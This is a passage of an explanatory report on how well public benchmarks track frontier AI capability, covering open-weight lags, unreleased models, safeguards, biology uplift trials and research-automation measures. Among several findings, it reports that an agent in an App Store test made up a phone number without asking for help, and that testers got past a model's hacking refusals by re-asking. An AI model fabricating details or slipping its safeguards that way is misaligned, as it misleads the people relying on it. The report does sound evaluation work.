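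Research groups disagree on whether the gap is growing. AISI had previously measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking for open-weight models released from January to September 2025, so they seemed to be catching up in that area. Epoch AI's estimate of their average lag in general capability rose from three months to four, so by that measure they had fallen slightly further behind. Both could be right, since hacking is only one ability, but a one-month change is small compared with the effect of choosing a different rule for measuring the lag.

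### Timing when models reach the same score

A third method measures the time between the first closed model reaching a given score and the first open-weight model reaching it. Analysts did this for 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, usually at every five percentage points. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 reached several of the same scores on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

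Based on about 110 measurements of the lag, the latest open-weight models are four to six months behind the most capable models on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 and has grown since.

Each interval is assigned to the date when the open-weight model arrived, so the result measures the age of the closed models that open-weight models have just matched. It doesn't predict how long open-weight models will take to match today's best. If closed models made a leap in April 2026 that took a year to match, an estimate for June would include none of that year. This may be a real problem, because AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began in two closed models that April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI warns that its own lag estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models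 will repeat those jumps.

The method also depends on which models each benchmark's owner tested. If the owner never tested a strong open-weight model, the measured interval runs until a later one is tested. The analysts dropped intervals where a missing model would probably have made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.7 first judged which intervals to drop, and the analysts then reinstated some of them but dropped no others.

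Two other biases probably make the gap look larger than it is. The first model to reach a score has often had a lucky run, and closed models get more chances at one because testers usually run more closed models. Scores also depend on who hosts the model. People who run private benchmarks often avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer, so they use outside companies that host the model and promise not to keep the data. A poor host can cut a model's score severely, as Epoch AI's tests of GLM-4.6 showed. This would most affect open-weight models on private benchmarks, where the gap is largest.

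### Do open-weight developers train for public tests?

The obvious explanation for the difference between public and private benchmark results is that developers of open-weight models train for public tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on both kinds of test. It largely avoided the hosting problem by running the model on rented chips under its own control, and it checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published result on one benchmark.

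DeepSeek's model roughly matched closed models that were about two months old on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, but on the benchmarks CAISI had committed to beforehand, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

| Benchmark | Questions | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | public | 97% | 92% | 100% |
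| GPQA Diamond (science) | public | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | public | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | semi-private | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (translating programs) | private | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | from a public training site | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 3 to 7 points on the first three benchmarks and by 33 to 39 on the others. Training for public tests would produce this pattern, but saturation would produce a similar one. GPT-5.5 can't lead by 30 points on a test where DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 97%, and flawed problems may limit even a perfect model to about 84% on SWE-bench Verified.

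The hacking benchmark also fits the simple explanation poorly. Its challenges come from a public site, yet its gap is the largest of the six. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 32% is an estimate from part of the benchmark. The model may be worse at long tasks that need tools, whether or not the questions are public. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, all three reasoning tests were private, so the comparison can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of the subject. Separating them would require pairs of tests that measure the same skill at the same difficulty, one public and one private.

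Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, doubts that any single figure captures the gap. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, Lambert (2026) presumes that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American ones, because they want to appear close behind. But he considers it naive to attribute their results to that focus alone, since their models are strong in use.

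Lambert adds an explanation that doesn't involve gaming. The richest American developers pay very large sums for new training tasks, and other developers buy similar tasks later for much less. Open-weight models would then keep up in coding, where tasks are plentiful, and fall further behind in newer fields such as accounting or law. If he is right, the lag on an established benchmark is a poor guide to the lag in a field that developers have only begun to train for.

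Later results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* are towards the upper end of the range. In October 2026, GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index, was six to seven months behind closed models. Open-weight models were also about seven months behind on a spatial reasoning test that uses photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

| Test | Open-weight models | Estimated lag |
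|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks in the developer's own report | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 2 months |
| ECI, lenient rule | best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| ECI, strict rule | best available, January to May 2026 | 6 months |
| 9 public benchmarks | most recent | 4 to 6 months |
| 8 private benchmarks | most recent | 8 to 10 months |
| Government suite covering five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |
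| Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | almost 7 months |
| Hacking index | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly | most recent, September 2026 | about 7 months |

The best open-weight model can probably do what released closed models could do four to eight months earlier, or somewhat longer ago on unfamiliar tasks. Ho and colleagues estimated that the time horizon grows about 7.6-fold a year. At that pace, a model four months behind the leader has about half its time horizon, and a model eight months behind has about a quarter.

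A lag in months also ignores price when it is measured at equal numbers of attempts. According to AISI, one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro got less far on average, so it isn't clear whether the extra attempts would make it better value.

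### How long do models exist before their release?

Closed models can be months old when the public first sees them. Buck's *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* gives two examples from OpenAI. The company finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. It kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for ten months, counting from November 2023, when the project already existed as Q*.

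Claude Mythos Preview is a more recent case. Anthropic began using the first version internally on 24 February 2026 and still had not released it to the public four months later, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*. But Anthropic published test results about a month after internal use began, so outsiders knew roughly what the model could do long before most of them could try it.

These intervals start at different points: the end of pretraining for GPT-4, the earliest known existence of the project for o1 and internal deployment for Mythos Preview. Training and testing continue after pretraining, and OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and further work on GPT-4 before releasing it. The seven-month interval is therefore longer than the time OpenAI had a finished GPT-4 before its release.

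Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also estimates the gap by asking how many months of future public information and rumours he would need to see to learn as much as he would by joining a frontier AI company. He guesses 2.5 months, similar to the median answer from the company staff he asked.

This is a guess about the value of information, not a measurement of how far public models lag. Buck thinks the most important thing insiders know about is companies' safety practices, with early knowledge of capabilities second. He also talks to researchers at these companies all the time, so a reader who relies on published benchmarks is presumably further behind than he is.

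Buck thinks companies now release models fairly soon after finishing them because of competition. A developer that holds back its best model loses customers to rivals, and he doubts that OpenAI could wait seven months today. He expects longer delays if one company gets far ahead, for instance because its models speed up its own research. That company would face less pressure to release its best model and would gain more by keeping it for itself.

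Companies and the US government limited public access to several models in 2026, despite competitive pressure to release them. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases by four American companies, lists GPT-5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and GPT-Rosalind as models that only approved organisations could use. US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos as well as Fable, which had been widely available. The US government also temporarily restricted the public release of GPT-5.6.

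Competition pushes companies to release ordinary improvements quickly. But companies and governments hold back the models that look most dangerous, which are also the ones closest to capability thresholds. The average delay across all releases may therefore be short, while the delay for these models is long.

Companies could be most likely to withhold their best models from the public in AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Half of those 20 expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth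 expected public release.

The most common argument for secrecy, made in 12 interviews, was that a company wouldn't want to give competitors a tool for catching up. In 10 interviews, researchers said that computing power spent on customers is not available for research. The main argument on the other side, also made in 10 interviews, was that companies need revenue and have to impress investors. One participant suggested that companies could earn revenue without releasing their strongest model by selling smaller models trained on its outputs. Only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part, so these counts are a weak guide to opinion in the field.

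People disagree about whether a wider gap would be good. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying releases while development and internal use continue leaves society less able to understand the technology and react to it. It accepts that a delay probably reduces misuse in the short term, but presents a company using a misaligned model to build the next one as the greater concern. Both sides agree that delays make public testing a worse guide to how capable existing models are.

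### The same model with and without its safeguards

OpenAI's public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, so an outsider who tests it on difficult hacking tasks might record a score near zero. That score would mostly reflect the safeguards rather than Astra's ability. Anthropic offers models in pairs, most recently Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Mythos 5.1 for approved organisations, so a refusal from Fable is not evidence that Mythos would fail the same task.

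Government testers can sometimes get around this. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly evaluated the hacking ability of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that they compared it with closed American models that had their main safeguards switched off.

One benchmark measured how far each model got towards a working attack on 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The leading American models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 averaged 32.2%. The American models gained full control in 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. On a 32-step attack on a simulated network, the American models completed 28.5 steps on average and Kimi K3 completed 17, although Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts.

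This comparison is suited to judging which model is more capable, but not what a member of the public could do with each one, because the public versions of the American models have their safeguards on. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without resistance. An attacker with no special access might therefore get more help from Kimi K3, which scored 32.2%, than from an American model that scored 76.2% in a government laboratory.

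Safeguards on open-weight models don't usually create much of a gap. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. A developer also can't monitor or ban users of a model that runs on someone else's computers.

Closed models' safeguards may also affect how capable open-weight models become. A US official has accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder points out that Anthropic blocks answers to advanced hacking requests, so training on Fable's outputs would pass on its general ability but leave out much of its hacking ability. That would explain why Kimi K3 does much better on general benchmarks than on hacking ones. The accusation is unproven, though, and Moonshot AI may simply have trained Kimi K3 less on hacking.

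Months are not a sensible unit for the third gap, because it depends on how well the safeguards work and how hard someone tries to get round them. Measuring it would mean running the same tasks on the same model with safeguards on and off, but outsiders can run them only with safeguards on.

### What can a reconstruction from public parts prove?

If a reconstruction of a company's system built from public parts completes a task, then frontier systems can do at least that much, because the company could run the same reconstruction itself. A failure doesn't show that the task is beyond the frontier, and even ten failed reconstructions would mostly be evidence about the public parts, particularly if all ten used the same model.

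Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, that required only one click from the victim. GLM-5.3 built them from security fixes, which the makers of the Firefox browser publish as code before users receive the update. This result gives a fairly strong lower bound on what closed models can do. GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind them on Epoch AI's hacking index, so the best closed models could probably have done the same around half a year earlier, unless GLM-5.3 is unusually good at this kind of task.

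The fixes helped GLM-5.3 a good deal, because a fix shows which lines of code were wrong and often suggests why, so the model didn't have to discover the flaw. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity includes finding previously unknown flaws as well as exploiting them, and this result is evidence only about exploitation. The finding is still serious because real attackers can read the same fixes.

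This kind of help matters even more when researchers try to reproduce a company's claim. Suppose a company announces that its unreleased model found an unknown flaw in a program with 5,000 files. Researchers then give a public model the one file that contains the flaw, and the model finds it. The company's model also had to find the right file, so the public model's success doesn't show that the company's result was nothing special.

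The difference can be large. Suppose the public model flags 90% of flawed files and 10% of sound ones. It would probably succeed in the researchers' test. Run on the whole program, it would probably flag the one flawed file along with about 500 sound ones, and someone would have to check them all. A fair reconstruction would give the public model the whole program, or at least a large sample of sound files, and count the false alarms.

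Researchers should also check whether the company published the flaw before the public model was trained, and whether a person picked the best of many answers. Any of these advantages weakens the claim that public models can match the original system. But they make a failure stronger evidence of the public model's limits, since a model that misses a flaw in the one file it was given is unlikely to find it among 5,000 files.

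### Access to models and records inside companies

Outsiders can learn about unreleased models directly if companies allow it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time, including the models' unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared private information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and the pace of progress.

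Unlike in some of METR's earlier arrangements, the companies had no right to approve the public report, but they decided which of their private information it could include. They could also withdraw silently before approving any of that information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

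METR also acknowledges in the report that it faced pressures outside its contracts. It needs good relations with the companies, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusions. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. An outsider can therefore use the report to learn about the frontier in general, but not to work out which company is closest to a threshold.

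The assessment covered a single month, and a much stronger model could have arrived the week after. Evaluators who work inside a company for longer could reduce this problem. METR had already used findings from a team that tested Anthropic's defences from within, and in September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company. OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators would see models before release, but the public would still depend on what they were allowed to publish.

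Companies can also publish measurements of their own work. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research Claude leads, under human supervision. Anthropic reported the share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The index measures something closer to Anthropic's AI research threshold than any public benchmark does, but Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and outsiders can't repeat them.

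The index also measures a share of the work, not the speed of progress. Suppose the 26% were a share of working time and Claude did its part instantly. The other 74% would still take as long as before, so research would go at most 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead and may do experiments that nobody would otherwise have run. It could also be much smaller if experiments have to wait for chips. The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is striking evidence of a change in how Anthropic works, but much weaker evidence that the pace of progress is about to double.

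Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmark scores can show that research automation is getting closer without showing how far away it is. Most current benchmarks test software engineering, and few test whether a model can choose which idea to pursue. The paper proposes 14 measures that together would track progress toward automation more fully.

Some of the proposed measures are experiments, such as comparing AI systems with people and with mixed teams on the same research tasks. Others come from company records: how researchers spend their time, how many there are, what the company uses its chips for, and which actions AI systems may take without human approval. Another is the share of research spending that goes on computing power. A rise from 80% to 90% might mean that AI is replacing staff, but it might equally mean that chips have become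 more expensive, so Chan and colleagues want people to read the measures together.

Outsiders could estimate a few of these. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with the number of researchers and the use of computing power, which can be estimated from public sources. For more sensitive figures, they recommend that companies report confidentially to governments, and industry-wide totals might then be published. This would protect commercial secrets, but an industry total could stay almost flat while one company automated most of its research, and Anthropic's threshold applies to a single company.

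## Does benchmark success carry over to the effects that thresholds describe?

Most capability thresholds concern what people or companies can achieve with a model, so a benchmark is most useful if its scores predict those results, a property called criterion validity. Researchers have compared beginners with and without AI in a biology laboratory, timed programmers with and without AI tools, and asked scientists to judge research done by AI agents. In all three fields, the benefits were smaller or less certain than expected from benchmark scores.

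### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help beginners with the laboratory work involved in making a virus. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that developers use to block dangerous requests.

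The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a type of virus common in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI completed it (5.2%), compared with five without AI (6.6%). The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

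Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues decided after the trial to also pool the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes the possibility that AI lowers the chance of success, but they put the probability of some benefit at about 85%. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of people with AI than without it completed the step.

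The trial was too small to reliably detect even a fairly large effect on the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) had expected 12% and 27%. Because only 6.6% of the internet group succeeded, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an increase to about 12% and a 73% chance of detecting one to about 17%.

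### Benchmark scores from the same period

One of the models in the trial was OpenAI's o3. In a post for METR (2026), a co-author of the trial recalls that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners biology problems to solve on a computer, some with AI and some without. The study had 57 participants, who could spend up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. Those working with AI could use models from the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Their results look very different from those in the laboratory:

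| Task | Beginners with internet only | Beginners with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (computer) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (computer) | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Programming task with DNA fragments (computer) | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long-Form Virology (computer) | 58.2% | 53.4% |
| Growing cells (laboratory) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Core sequence (laboratory) | 6.6% | 5.2% |

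Beginners with AI outscored experts who had only the internet on both the virology test (where the experts scored 22.2%) and the pathogen test (where they scored 31.0%). Zhang and colleagues report that AI made beginners 4.16 times as accurate overall, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a ratio of roughly 3.5, which is better to compare with the laboratory estimate of 1.42 because both are ratios of success rates. The two ratios are still far apart, but the studies used different people and tasks, and only ten people took the written tests in the computer study.

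Long-Form Virology was the exception. Zhang and colleagues gave all the participants the scientific paper describing the key method, which probably removed most of AI's advantage. So the same model can provide a lot of uplift or none, depending on what the comparison group already has.

The models also often scored higher alone than beginners did using them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while beginners with AI scored 25.3%. Some of a model's ability is evidently lost when a person has to ask the questions and decide which answers to trust.

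### Interpreting the laboratory result

The laboratory trial neither validates nor refutes biology benchmarks. To test whether benchmark scores predict practical help, researchers would have to compare several models and see whether those with higher scores helped people more. Hong and colleagues let participants switch freely between models, so they could only compare AI with no AI. The trial also doesn't rule out a large benefit, since its estimate for a typical task is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate.

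People who know the trial well disagree about how to read it. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, which ran the trial, describes a positive trend. The co-author writing for METR thinks the result suggests that the AI of that time posed less risk than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. But he warns that such trials measure both a model's ability and people's skill at using it, and may underestimate what a more practised user could do.

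Lack of hands-on skill could explain the small effect. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because it is easier to learn sterile technique by watching someone. Benchmark questions also tend to come from experts who know the right terms, while a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. However, people who used AI more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so lack of use doesn't seem to fully explain the small effect.

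Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) argue in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models' bad advice was an important part of the problem. They looked at the DNA task, in which participants had to choose a suitable method and the right pieces from a set of 17 before starting the laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces, but only 12 of them (21%) made the correct DNA, which suggested that the hands-on work was the main obstacle.

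But many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces as well as right ones. According to the participants' notebooks, only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. If 12 of those 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was 41%. The rate for beginners in general may be lower, because people who made the right choices may also have been better at laboratory work. Even so, many of the failures came from wrong choices that the models should have helped to prevent.

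The distinction matters for later models, which can give better advice even if beginners' laboratory skills stay the same. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the researchers had found, and handle badly written questions better. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. Their findings are good evidence that the advice has improved, but only another laboratory trial could measure how much that helps beginners.

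Trials can't easily keep up with new models. Four frontier models came out while this trial was running, and a team of four had spent more than a year on the project. It cost $1.9 million, which is between the estimated costs of two well-known biology benchmarks ($0.4 million and $2.9 million). The co-author proposes running trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that developers apply to each model in between.

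Without such checks, benchmark makers have to guess which questions matter. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many biology tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers theorise are relevant to real risks.

Smaller trials are quicker but can be almost impossible to interpret. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which beginners used either Kimi K3 or Reflection's model Beam to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, without doing any laboratory work. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total. The result was not statistically significant, and a single participant could have changed the conclusion.

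Even a large effect in the laboratory wouldn't necessarily mean an equal increase in harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. This is only a forecast, but it makes sense, because an attacker also needs materials, a place to work and a reason to attack.

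### From passing tests to releasing software

In METR's 2025 trial, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools, mostly with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. They took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards, they believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, so even experienced programmers can be wrong about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

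That result is now largely out of date. In METR's February 2026 follow-up, programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, although the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took about 4% less time. Many participants avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the study probably missed some of the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR decided to redesign it.

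METR also asked people who maintain open-source projects to review AI-written fixes for problems in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the benchmark's tests. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, who normally can, had no chance to respond to criticism. Some rejected fixes might have needed only a small change, but passing scores still overstated how much of the work was ready to use.

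Newer studies have found larger effects, at least on the amount of code. In a July 2026 study by He and colleagues, AI use was associated with 2.09 times as many pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. In September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

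A 180% increase means 2.8 times as much coding activity, while there were 1.3 times as many releases. If both numbers described the same teams, each release would have involved up to 2.15 times as much coding activity as before. The extra work might have improved the releases, or much of it might have had little value. Downloads did not increase, which is some evidence for the second explanation, though downloads also depend on how many people want the software.

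These results are hard to apply to Anthropic's AI research threshold, because a company could double its pull requests without doubling its rate of progress or replacing its research staff.

### Engineering and judgement in AI research

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI research more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had a similar outcome.

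Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents would fail, and scientists may be especially strict when judging work on their own questions. But the outcome is consistent with the concern that benchmarks of well-specified engineering tasks leave out much of a researcher's job. An agent that can run experiments may still choose the wrong ones or draw conclusions the results don't support.

There is some evidence that models have research judgement in narrower settings. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and sometimes outperformed human experts. This result doesn't contradict the one from Kirgis and colleagues, because predicting which of two ideas will score higher is easier than coming up with an idea or deciding which problem is worth solving.

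Time horizons also look quite different on tests and at work. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about three hours on its own tasks. The writer Ramez Naam reads a figure of roughly 15 minutes from OpenAI's chart of how its models perform on the company's real research tasks. Three hours is 12 times as long, but several differences prevent a direct comparison:

- The models come from different companies.
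- METR chose its tasks for testing and gave them clear instructions, while OpenAI's tasks came from its own research.
- METR mostly scores tasks automatically, while someone may have to judge whether real research was successful.
- Task lengths depend on how well people know the work, and OpenAI's staff may know theirs better than METR's testers do.
- Staff may not give AI a typical sample of their work. They might choose tasks they expect it to manage, or difficult ones they are stuck on.
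- Naam read his number from a chart, which adds some error of its own.

The contrast is a good reason not to assume that a model with a three-hour horizon on METR's tasks can reliably do three hours of a researcher's work, but it isn't good evidence that AI is 12 times worse at real research than at tests.

Economists have tried to work out how much practical help would be needed for AI to keep speeding up its own development. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start with the efficiency of training algorithms, A, and the rate at which researchers improve it, Ȧ. C is the capability of the resulting AI. Progress keeps accelerating, even with no additional people or computing power, if

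ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in the first quantity when the second rises by 1%. The first term describes how past improvements affect the search for new ones. In most industries this term is well below 1 because improvements get harder to find. The other two terms describe the feedback through AI, in which better algorithms produce more capable models that help improve the algorithms.

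As an illustration, suppose the first term is 0.4, a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.5% more capable, and a 1% increase in capability raises the rate of improvement by 0.8%. The total is then 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. AI would be helping a good deal, but progress would still slow down without more staff or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for acceleration to sustain itself, each extra ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Engineers' reported gains suggest about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, although the effect seems to be growing. This estimate is very rough, and METR's 2025 trial gives reason to doubt programmers' reports of their own speed. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration also differs from Anthropic's threshold. At 9% per point, a rise of eight points would double research productivity, and a company might double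 its pace of progress without ever reaching self-sustaining acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow abilities from broad ones. AI might become excellent at optimising whatever AI research benchmarks measure without improving as much at other valuable work. For example, between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms made it 700 times faster to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2, but this goal is easy to specify and measure. Such narrow gains could speed up parts of AI research without bringing AI much closer to thresholds in other fields.

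### Why scores and results diverge

Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that benchmark tasks are usually well defined, self-contained and easy to check. At work, people often have to find out what needs doing, change their goals partway through, and persuade colleagues that the result is good. Whoever writes a benchmark has already chosen the problem and decided what counts as an answer, so a model can get full marks without doing that part of the work.

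Automatic grading can check whether a program behaves correctly on particular inputs, but it is much worse at checking whether people will understand the code next year. The maintainers who rejected AI-written fixes could consider both. Experienced programmers also know things about their projects that nobody has written down, such as why an odd-looking piece of code has to stay. Self-contained benchmark tasks don't require this knowledge.

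Laboratory benchmarks can also be too tidy. Many use charts and images that scientists selected for publication, while everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments and ambiguous pictures. For this reason, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduced 100 tasks based on raw data. Simulated experiments also leave things out. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), which tests plans for copying and assembling DNA, uses a simulator that can't capture all the variation in materials and handling. Its makers say it doesn't directly measure whether models improve experiments at the bench.

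Robots may reduce the need for physical skill. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes a project in which GPT-5 designed experiments and an automated laboratory ran them. Over more than 36,000 experiments in six months, the cost of making a test protein fell to $422 per gram, from the previous best of $698. But people chose the problem and set the limits, and the biggest improvement came when they both gave GPT-5 new tools and switched to better biological materials, so it is hard to tell how much of the 40% saving was due to the model.

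When one job in a company speeds up, a slower job can still limit overall output. Suppose a team's reviewers can check ten code changes a day. If AI raises the number of proposed changes from ten to 20 a day, the team still can't safely release more than ten until it hires more reviewers or finds a faster way to check them. AI research has similar limits. Cunningham and colleagues list human judgement, data and computing power for experiments among the possible bottlenecks.

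These causes affect some thresholds more than others. A criminal doesn't need a maintainer's approval or readable code, and a cyberattack often either works or doesn't, as in an automatically graded test. Success on hacking benchmarks may therefore carry over to real use better than success on software or biology benchmarks, although practice targets are often easier than well-defended ones. The security incidents of 2026 showed that AI systems could use their hacking abilities outside test environments.

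### When tests hide what a model can do

A test can also make a model look less capable than it is. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), researchers had a model write programs for a laboratory robot that assembles DNA. The programs did better in three real experiments, all of which produced the right DNA, than in simulation. The researchers think this was because the model didn't always check its work in the simulation. In the real experiments, they kept showing it the error messages until the program ran, and it usually needed only one correction. A few trivial mistakes had hidden a useful ability, but three successes with one procedure are too few to estimate how reliable that ability is.

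Kapoor and colleagues propose "open-world evaluations" to find abilities that ordinary benchmarks miss. These typically involve a few long tasks in real settings, and people may help when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested. Evaluators read the records of what the agent did instead of relying on a single score. Not all open-world evaluations have every one of these features, and some take place in closed environments.

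Kapoor and colleagues' App Store test was the first of these evaluations. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, had to write a simple breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, prepare screenshots and complete Apple's forms. They told the agent that this was a test, and rehearsed the process twice without submitting anything. In the actual run, the agent took about 45 minutes to build and submit the app, and Apple approved it ten days later.

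People stepped in five times. Four were due to Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it had lost track of login details it already had. Building and submitting the app cost $25 of the roughly $1,000 total. The agent spent the rest checking whether Apple had finished its review, although partway through it cut the cost of checking from $35 an hour to $3.

The records also revealed problems that the successful outcome alone would not have shown. When Apple's form asked for a phone number, the agent made one up instead of asking for help. The app has a sound switch that does nothing, and one of its screenshots has obvious formatting errors. Apple approved the app anyway, so even an outside company's approval was a rather weak test of quality.

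A single success is evidence that an agent can do a task, but not that it can do so reliably. Open-world evaluations are also hard to repeat exactly, and they can't rank models well because luck may affect the results more than the difference between two agents does. The more people help an agent, the harder it is to tell how much it did itself. Kapoor and colleagues accept these limits because they want early warning of abilities that may soon become common. They told Apple about their findings four weeks before publication, in case agents began to flood the App Store with submissions.

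They also recommend that evaluators state beforehand what a success would show. When Claude agents built a working compiler, a program that translates code into a form computers can run, admirers saw months of expert work done in days, while critics saw a product well below professional standards. Both descriptions were reasonable, and which one matters depends on the threshold. A flawed but working compiler could be a useful early warning about AI's engineering ability, but it wouldn't show that AI could replace the engineers who have to maintain it.

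## Can a benchmark show that a threshold has or has not been reached?

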